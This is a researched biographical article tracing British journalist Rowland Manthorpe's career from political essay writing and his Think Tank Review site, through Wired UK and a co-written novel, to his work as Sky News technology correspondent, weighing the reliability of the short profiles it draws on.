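# Rowland Manthorpe: from Wired UK writer to Sky News technology correspondent

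## Education, political writing and early journalism, to 2015

Rowland Manthorpe is a British journalist who covers technology for Sky News, on television and online, as its technology correspondent. He joined Sky in August 2018 from *Wired UK*, where he had been an editor since October 2015. His earlier career, much of it in political writing, is harder to trace.

There seems to be no full-length biography of Manthorpe, so the outline of his career rests on short profiles from publishers, an ebook seller and an event organiser. Subjects usually supply or at least approve such profiles. These profiles are decent evidence for job titles, which former colleagues could easily contradict, but weaker evidence for anything vague or flattering. They also contain few dates, so articles with his byline are a better guide to what he was doing in a given year.

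Manthorpe studied history at Cambridge and political theory at the London School of Economics, according to an author note from the ebook seller Everand, which is the fullest account of his education. The order suggests a first degree at Cambridge and postgraduate work in London, but the note gives no dates, college or degree titles. Neither subject is technical, and his first known success was in political writing.

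### The Ben Pimlott Prize

Manthorpe won the Ben Pimlott Prize for Political Writing, in 2006 according to his speaker biography for SXSW London, a technology and culture festival. The Guardian and the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party, awarded the prize jointly. They had set it up the year before in memory of the historian Ben Pimlott, who died in 2004 aged 58. Pimlott was best known for political biography, including a life of the Labour prime minister Harold Wilson. The British Academy's memoir of Pimlott describes a scholar from a thoroughly Fabian background whose academic work and public life both reflected his interest in the centre left, and who was respected well beyond it.

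Neither Manthorpe's winning essay nor the question that entrants had to answer appears to be online. The subject was very probably Britishness, since two other entrants posted their essays on their blogs and both wrote about British national identity. The Fabian Society had also been discussing the topic. Gordon Brown, then chancellor of the exchequer, spoke at its conference on Britishness on 14 January 2006, and the historian Christopher Harvie wrote a reply to his speech.

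Two entries from the competition survive. Briggs (2006), in *The Ben Pimlott Essay Prize 2006*, argued that British leaders since the war had shared a belief in their country's uniqueness, and that this belief explained much of their foreign policy. He traced it from Churchill, who called for a united Europe but reserved a separate role for Britain, through Attlee's atomic bomb, Eden's Suez and Thatcher's Falklands to Blair's war in Iraq. He attributed the belief to the loss of empire, and thought it had diverted money and attention from the post-war economy and left Britain lastingly cool towards Europe. Briggs preferred the example of Wilson, who kept Britain out of Vietnam, and quoted Pimlott's biography of him in support.

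Hugh-Jones (2006), in *My entry for the Pimlott Prize*, started from the class structure at home. He argued that national identity is basically loyalty to a group of people, and that shared values or institutions rest on that loyalty. Every class once had to show it in war, and most people could not afford to emigrate anyway. Now that mass armies were gone and travel was cheap, successful people had grown closer to their counterparts abroad than to their poorer compatriots. People in places that were falling behind would eventually ask those in the rich parts of the country whose side they were on. He concluded that if the left wanted a Britishness without ethnicity, it would have to protect those places from globalisation and accept a tough line on immigration. The alternative was to embrace the world market and let the old loyalties die.

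Hugh-Jones published his essay on 15 May 2006, after it failed to make the shortlist, so the judges had evidently drawn one up by then. Both entries are sustained arguments about history and political ideas, each more than two thousand words long. Such writing is very different from news reporting, and it fits what Manthorpe had studied. Neither essay indicates what position he took himself.

### Policy work and freelance writing

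The profiles give no dates between the prize and the start of 2015, and their accounts of his early career differ. TV Newsroom, a website about British television news, says he started out as a freelance writer for newspapers and magazines. SXSW London's biography says he worked in policy and doesn't mention freelancing. An author note at openDemocracy, a British website for political commentary, lists the papers that had published him and the positions he held when it was written, but doesn't mention a policy job or how he started.

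| Profile | Approximate date | His early career |
|---|---|---|
| openDemocracy | Around early 2015 | Published in the Guardian, Observer, Atlantic and Sunday Telegraph; three posts at once |
| Everand | October 2015 or later | Cambridge and LSE; the Pimlott Prize; the same four titles, plus the Spectator |
| TV Newsroom | August 2018 or later | Began as a freelance for the same four titles, among others |
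| SXSW London | Around 2025 or later | "Worked in policy"; co-wrote a novel; won the Pimlott Prize in 2006 |

These accounts are compatible, since he could have written for newspapers while working in policy. If TV Newsroom is right that he started out as a freelance, the policy work came later or ran alongside it, most likely in the undated years after 2006. None of the four profiles names an employer, a role or a field of policy, so "worked in policy" could mean anything from a research post at a think tank to a job in government. Policy work would help to explain his next project, which relied on close knowledge of how think tanks behave, but the connection is a guess.

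The list of newspapers is more reliable, since three of the profiles give the same four titles and anyone can check a newspaper's archive. But it doesn't show how often he wrote for each paper, or on what subjects. openDemocracy calls him an "award-winning" writer, and the Pimlott Prize is the only award named in any of the profiles.

### Think Tank Review

By February 2015 Manthorpe was editing Think Tank Review, a website he had founded to review think tanks' policy reports much as a newspaper reviews books. On 20 February Research to Action, a website about getting research used, republished a post that Richard Darlington of WonkComms had written for Think Tank Review. WonkComms was a blog for think-tank communications staff.

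Manthorpe explained the idea in a signed article for openDemocracy, which On Think Tanks reprinted on 10 April 2015. He probably wrote it in March, because he says that a report the think tank Demos published in February came out "last month". The article is partly an advertisement for his own site and partly an analysis, and it is the best surviving record of his views on evidence and the press before he joined Wired.

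Manthorpe opens *The best idea nobody's ever heard of* (2015) by asking whether anyone reads policy reports. World Bank researchers had counted downloads of the reports on the bank's website between 2008 and 2012. Nearly a third had never been downloaded, and another 40% had been downloaded fewer than a hundred times. These figures come from one large international institution, so they are only suggestive about a small think tank in London. Manthorpe supports them with admissions from a recent conference, where several politicians and a British civil servant told the head of news at another think tank, IPPR, that they did not read reports in full.

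Yet Manthorpe argued that the same reports have influence because newspapers bring them to the public. A think tank can turn its work into a news story with the phrase "according to a report released today", and he thought this won think tanks more coverage than companies with far larger media budgets received. The previous week, the Independent, the Guardian and the Daily Mail had all covered a Social Market Foundation report on inequality, with nearly identical quotations. He complained that none of them had asked whether the report's assumptions were correct or its solutions practical.

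His next example is the selective reporting of a large University College London study of how migration affects benefits and public services. The Guardian reported that migrants had contributed £25 billion to the British economy, while the Daily Mail reported that migrants from outside Europe had left a £100 billion hole in the public finances. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact concluded that both stories were accurate. Each paper had reported the part of the study that suited it. By this point the article is a fairly sharp criticism of journalism, his own profession, at least as much as of think tanks.

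Finally, Manthorpe argues that because think tanks compete with one another, none has a reason to promote a rival's work, and each issues its reports as though they settled the matter. He estimates that 20 to 30 reports came out every week, with no central place to look up everything on a subject such as housing. Better publicity would get more reports noticed but wouldn't improve them. He gives no source for the weekly figure or for his claim that reports in Britain were "almost never reviewed", though both are plausible.

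Think Tank Review asked people who worked in a report's field, such as education or urban planning, to read it and write a short review. Manthorpe wanted them to judge whether the evidence was sound and the proposals achievable, and to pick out any good ideas buried in a long PDF. He describes no scoring system, so the verdict depended on the reviewer. The site also summarised reports, sent out a weekly newsletter and kept a searchable database. Manthorpe admitted that the database was incomplete, and he and his colleagues were updating it by hand.

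The review of a February 2015 Demos report shows how the process worked. The report proposed community supermarkets, which sell groceries below market price, as an answer to food poverty. Left Foot Forward (2015), a left-wing political blog, covered it the day it came out and mostly repeated its argument that food banks help families in a crisis, with perhaps nine days of guaranteed food a year, while a cheap shop could sustain them for longer. The Guardian used the report as the starting point for a short feature. Think Tank Review sent it to the Trussell Trust, the country's largest provider of food banks, whose reviewer called it "unusually naïve" and unworkable. Demos chose not to reply in print but met the trust to discuss the criticisms.

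This was more scrutiny than the report had received from either of the outlets Manthorpe mentions, but the reviewer, which he identified clearly, was the Trussell Trust, and it had a stake in the plan. In a separate statement, the trust said that Demos wanted to replace half of Britain's food banks with community supermarkets by 2020, and accused Demos of misrepresenting the trust's figures. The trust was therefore reviewing a plan to close down a good part of its own work. Its criticisms may still have been right, and it did support Demos's call for more research, but a reader would have needed a second review, or a reply from Demos, to judge between them.

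openDemocracy's author note calls Think Tank Review the "first ever" publication to review the work of Britain's think tanks. Taken broadly, the claim is doubtful. The Council of the EU's *Think Tank Review* (2014) already had the same name and gave plenty of space to British subjects, although it was a library's digest of new papers from across Europe and did not set out to grade them. A closer precedent is the Think Twice Think Tank Review Project, an American scheme for expert reviews of think-tank publications on education. Transparify, which rates think tanks on how openly they disclose their funding, has recommended it as a kind of quality control. British think tanks had faced judges as well: the Scottish writer Gerry Hassan quotes the panel of one set of awards lamenting a poor year, but awards of that sort assess whole organisations. What may have been new was a publication devoted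 to expert reviews of individual British reports in every field of policy. In that narrower form the claim is plausible, though it rests on a note that Manthorpe probably supplied himself.

It is unclear how long the site lasted. The introduction to the April reprint still described it as an experiment and asked readers to help or suggest what it should do.

### The Future Laboratory and May2015

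Manthorpe held three posts at the time of openDemocracy's note, including the one at Think Tank Review. He was also senior journalist at The Future Laboratory, a London consultancy that forecasts consumer trends for businesses, where he wrote about innovation in technology and media. This is the earliest sign of technology as his regular subject. Writing for a consultancy would have differed from newspaper reporting, but it gave him some background in the subject before he joined a technology magazine.

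In his third post he stayed in politics, as a contributing editor at May2015, a website that the New Statesman, a left-leaning political weekly, set up to cover the polls and data of the 2015 general election. Five months after the vote on 7 May, he became an associate editor at Wired UK.

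## Writer and editor at Wired UK, 2015 to 2018

*Wired UK* is the British offshoot of the American technology magazine *Wired*. A first British edition, partly owned by Guardian Media Group, ran from 1995 to 1997, and the magazine Manthorpe joined launched in 2009. It covers culture, the economy and politics as well as science and technology, so Manthorpe, who had spent years on politics and then on consumer trends, was a reasonable choice.

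Manthorpe started as associate editor in October 2015, became senior editor in January 2018, according to TV Newsroom, and left for Sky News that August. He was associate editor for more than two years and senior editor for only about seven months, but his SXSW London speaker biography mentions only the senior editor post.

### Associate editor

The clearest description of Manthorpe's job at Wired UK is in a 2016 speaker biography from Advertising Week, a marketing industry conference. He wrote about the effects of technology on "culture, business and politics". The biography doesn't mention commissioning or editing other people's work, so he may have been mainly a writer, whatever his title. The Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), which organises public debates on philosophy, called him "an editor of Wired" without giving further detail.

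The job brought him into contact with many new technology companies. In an interview about his novel, he said he was amazed at how much help and advice startups received. He thought universities, by contrast, tended to leave students alone with very demanding work, and he wondered whether people were too attached to the idea of the lone researcher. This passing remark is one of the few surviving comments in which he draws on his work at the magazine.

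These profiles don't name any article he wrote for *Wired UK*, so they give a better idea of what he covered than of what he found out. They also don't mention artificial intelligence, which became a large part of his later work.

Manthorpe worked under two editors, David Rowan and Greg Williams. Rowan had run the magazine since its launch in 2009. *Wired UK magazine appoints Greg Williams as new editor* (Beeson, 2017) reported that Rowan was leaving to build his own business and work with startups, and that Williams, his deputy since 2010, would take over at the start of February 2017. Manthorpe was promoted to senior editor 11 months later, presumably by Williams. It is unclear how much the promotion changed his duties.

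### *Confidence*

While he was associate editor, Manthorpe also published *Confidence*, a comic novel written with Kirstin Smith. Bloomsbury published it on 25 August 2016, according to NetGalley's *Confidence* (2016), a listing on a site that offers advance copies to reviewers. Its main characters are two final-year students. Ellie is failing to write a 15,000-word dissertation on Nietzsche, and is drawn into campus politics when her online rant about sexism at the university goes viral. Charlie, who wants to be an entrepreneur, has just left the girlfriend who organised his life, and drifts towards a group of hard-drinking "ladz" whom he finds both awful and magnetic. The chapters alternate with non-fiction passages on Nietzsche, whom Manthorpe had come to regard as the philosopher of confidence. In Shiny New Books' *Confidence by Rowland Manthorpe and Kirstin Smith*, the reviewer, a former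 university lecturer, called it one of the funniest novels she had read that year and a "pretty damning account" of how university can destroy a student's interest in education. This single, very favourable review doesn't show how the book did more widely.

The same reviewer interviewed both writers for Shiny New Books' *Questions for Kirstin Smith & Rowland Manthorpe about Confidence*. Manthorpe had started alone, planning a mixture of fiction and non-fiction, but he had little experience of writing at length and got stuck. Smith, who had been giving him notes, suggested that they write it together. He drafted most of the philosophy and she drafted most of the story, and they swapped and rewrote each other's pages many times. Smith also translated the quotations from Nietzsche. Manthorpe wanted a story because he found most discussion of confidence too abstract and removed from the messiness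 of real life. Bloomsbury's publicity compared the book to Alain de Botton's *Essays in Love*. Manthorpe agreed it was the closest in style, but he had found de Botton's characters hard to engage with and treated *Essays in Love* as a provocation more than a model. He named Michel Foucault and John Gray as the philosophers who had affected him most, and said the approach to the history of concepts he learnt during his degree had been "hugely influential".

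### The Google and Facebook exclusives

SXSW London's biography of Manthorpe credits him with breaking "exclusive stories about Google and Facebook" at *Wired UK*. It gives no headlines or dates, and it appeared some seven years after he left the magazine. TV Newsroom's profile covers the same job but doesn't mention any exclusives. An "exclusive" can be something new that a reporter uncovered, or only an interview or announcement that a company gave one outlet before the others. "Broke" suggests the first, but there is no way to tell without the stories themselves.

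The Google story may be a long *Wired UK* article about Foundem, a British price-comparison site whose founders, Shivaun and Adam Raff, blamed Google for its decline. The Raffs complained to the European Commission that Google favoured its own services in search results, and in June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its shopping service an illegal advantage. Google lost its final appeal in 2024. The *New York Times Magazine* published a long article on the Raffs in February 2018. The *Wired UK* article evidently came out close to that date, which would be around the time Manthorpe became senior editor.

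In *The Real Reason Foundem Foundered*, the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, objected to both articles. It accused the two magazines of telling a David and Goliath story and of misunderstanding both Google's search engine and Foundem's claims of harm. The paper suggested that Foundem may have been just another startup whose founders had a good idea and not much else. It thought the case raised the more useful question of what a successful platform owes the companies that come to depend on it. That question is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the complaint. A badly run company can still be harmed by a rival's unlawful conduct, and the Commission had to decide whether Google had abused its position, however well Foundem was managed.

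The critique attributes the article only to *Wired UK*, so it isn't evidence that Manthorpe wrote it. Even if he did, the piece doesn't fit the biography's description very well. The think tank called the two articles the latest in a "cottage industry" of writing about Foundem, and the dispute had been public for years. A long feature could have contained new interviews or documents, but the main story was already known.

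The Facebook exclusive is even harder to identify. The biggest Facebook story of Manthorpe's time at the magazine was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of users. The Observer and the New York Times broke that story in March 2018, so his exclusive must have been a different story or, at most, a later development in that one. The biography is the only source found so far for either exclusive.

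### The politics vertical

SXSW London also says that Manthorpe launched "WIRED's first ever politics vertical" (a vertical is a section of a news site devoted to one subject). His political essay prize and his time editing Think Tank Review would have prepared him well for this. There was plenty of politics to cover in those years, including the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and the 2017 general election. But the biography doesn't give the section's dates or any details of what it published.

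It is unclear whether "WIRED" here includes the American edition. The biography calls his employer "WIRED UK" earlier in the same sentence, then drops the "UK" when it mentions the vertical. Advertising Week and IAI both call the British magazine "Wired", so the shorter name may not be a deliberate reference to both editions.

The American magazine announced its own politics vertical in November 2023. Axios' *Wired to launch politics vertical ahead of 2024 election* (2023) drew on a staff memo from Katie Drummond, who had become Wired's global editorial director that August. She planned a team of an editor and four full-time writers, along with freelancers and newsletters, to cover technology's effect on elections and politics in the United States and abroad. Axios presented the vertical as new and didn't mention a British predecessor. That doesn't contradict Manthorpe's claim, since anything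 he launched at *Wired UK* would have come at least five years earlier, and an American news site could easily have overlooked it.

It is hard to date the start of a magazine's politics coverage, because it can cover politics for years without giving it a section. According to Axios, the American edition of Wired hired the journalist John Heilemann to cover the 1996 presidential election in a feature called Netizen, and later reported extensively on internet privacy and national security. Roush (2025), in *Why Wired now covers the intersection between tech and politics*, reproduced part of an El País interview in which the questioner told Drummond that Wired had begun covering politics "for the first time" under her. Taken literally, that was wrong by more than a quarter of a century. Drummond replied by describing the editor and reporters she had hired.

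So the most natural and plausible reading of the claim is that Manthorpe set up the first politics section at *Wired UK*, and he may well have done so. He certainly didn't introduce politics to Wired as a whole. Setting up the section would have given him some experience of organising coverage, which the description of his work in 2016 doesn't show. If he launched it as senior editor, he had at most seven months to run it before he moved to Sky.

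## Technology correspondent at Sky News, from 2018

Manthorpe joined Sky News in August 2018. TV Newsroom calls him its technology correspondent but doesn't say whether he had that title from the start. His profiles mention no other post at Sky.

Sky originally created the post for Tom Cheshire, who was an associate editor at Wired, as Manthorpe was for most of his time there. TV Newsroom reported that Cheshire would start in March, but didn't give the year. He was to be responsible for all of the channel's technology news and analysis, on television and online. Matthew Bayley, Sky's head of specialist journalism, said technology was increasingly important to the broadcaster's customers and that he wanted "original and imaginative" work.

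This is the fullest description of the job, though the duties may have changed by the time Manthorpe took it on. Cheshire later became Sky's data and forensics correspondent. It is unclear when he left the technology role, so Manthorpe may not have succeeded him directly.

### Colleagues on the same subject

At least two other Sky journalists have covered technology during Manthorpe's time there. Tom Clarke, the science and technology editor, spent more than 17 years at the news producer ITN, where he was science editor of ITV News and Channel 4 News. TV Newsroom's undated profile of Clarke lists his subjects as COVID, climate and "how tech is transforming lives". Arthi Nachiappan, a former economics correspondent at The Times, has had the same title as Manthorpe. The listing that names her is also undated, but it must date from January 2024 or later because it mentions a colleague who arrived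 that month.

It is hard to tell how the three divided the work. SXSW London describes Manthorpe as reporting on "the many areas tech is transforming lives", and TV Newsroom uses almost the same words about Clarke. The phrase probably came from Sky and is too broad to distinguish one journalist's beat from another's.

Clarke has covered artificial intelligence. Sky News created a reporter powered by ChatGPT, probably in 2023, to see whether AI could replace its journalists. In Sky's announcement of the experiment, Clarke said that programs that generate language and video could "comfortably replace" some of the tasks journalists did, but that the imagination and rigour of human reporters made his own job safe for now. The announcement doesn't indicate whether Manthorpe agreed or took part in the experiment.

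### Artificial intelligence and his present role

Manthorpe's speaker page for London Tech Week, a technology industry event, is the clearest evidence that AI is one of his subjects. It says he "covers AI" at Sky News and lists him for a session on 9 June 2026 called "AI for Global Impact: Solving the Defining Challenges of Our Time", without specifying whether he chaired it or spoke on a panel. The session was in the event's "AI Arena", which gave the organisers a good reason to single out his AI work, so the description doesn't show that he had stopped covering other technology. SXSW London listed him under the broader heading "Frontier Technologies", on a page with no session or date.

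None of these profiles mentions a specific report he has made for Sky. After eight years there he must have a large body of signed work, and only that work could show when he began covering AI, what he has found out and where he has given his own judgement.

London Tech Week's page is also the latest dated evidence found for his job. Manthorpe was a technology correspondent at Sky News in June 2026 and probably still was in December, although the later date is an assumption. An online list of Sky's on-air staff, last updated in July 2026 or later, omits him, but this is weak evidence that he has left. The list also omits Nachiappan, includes no technology correspondent at all, and cites a Sky page retrieved in October 2025, eight months before the London Tech Week session.
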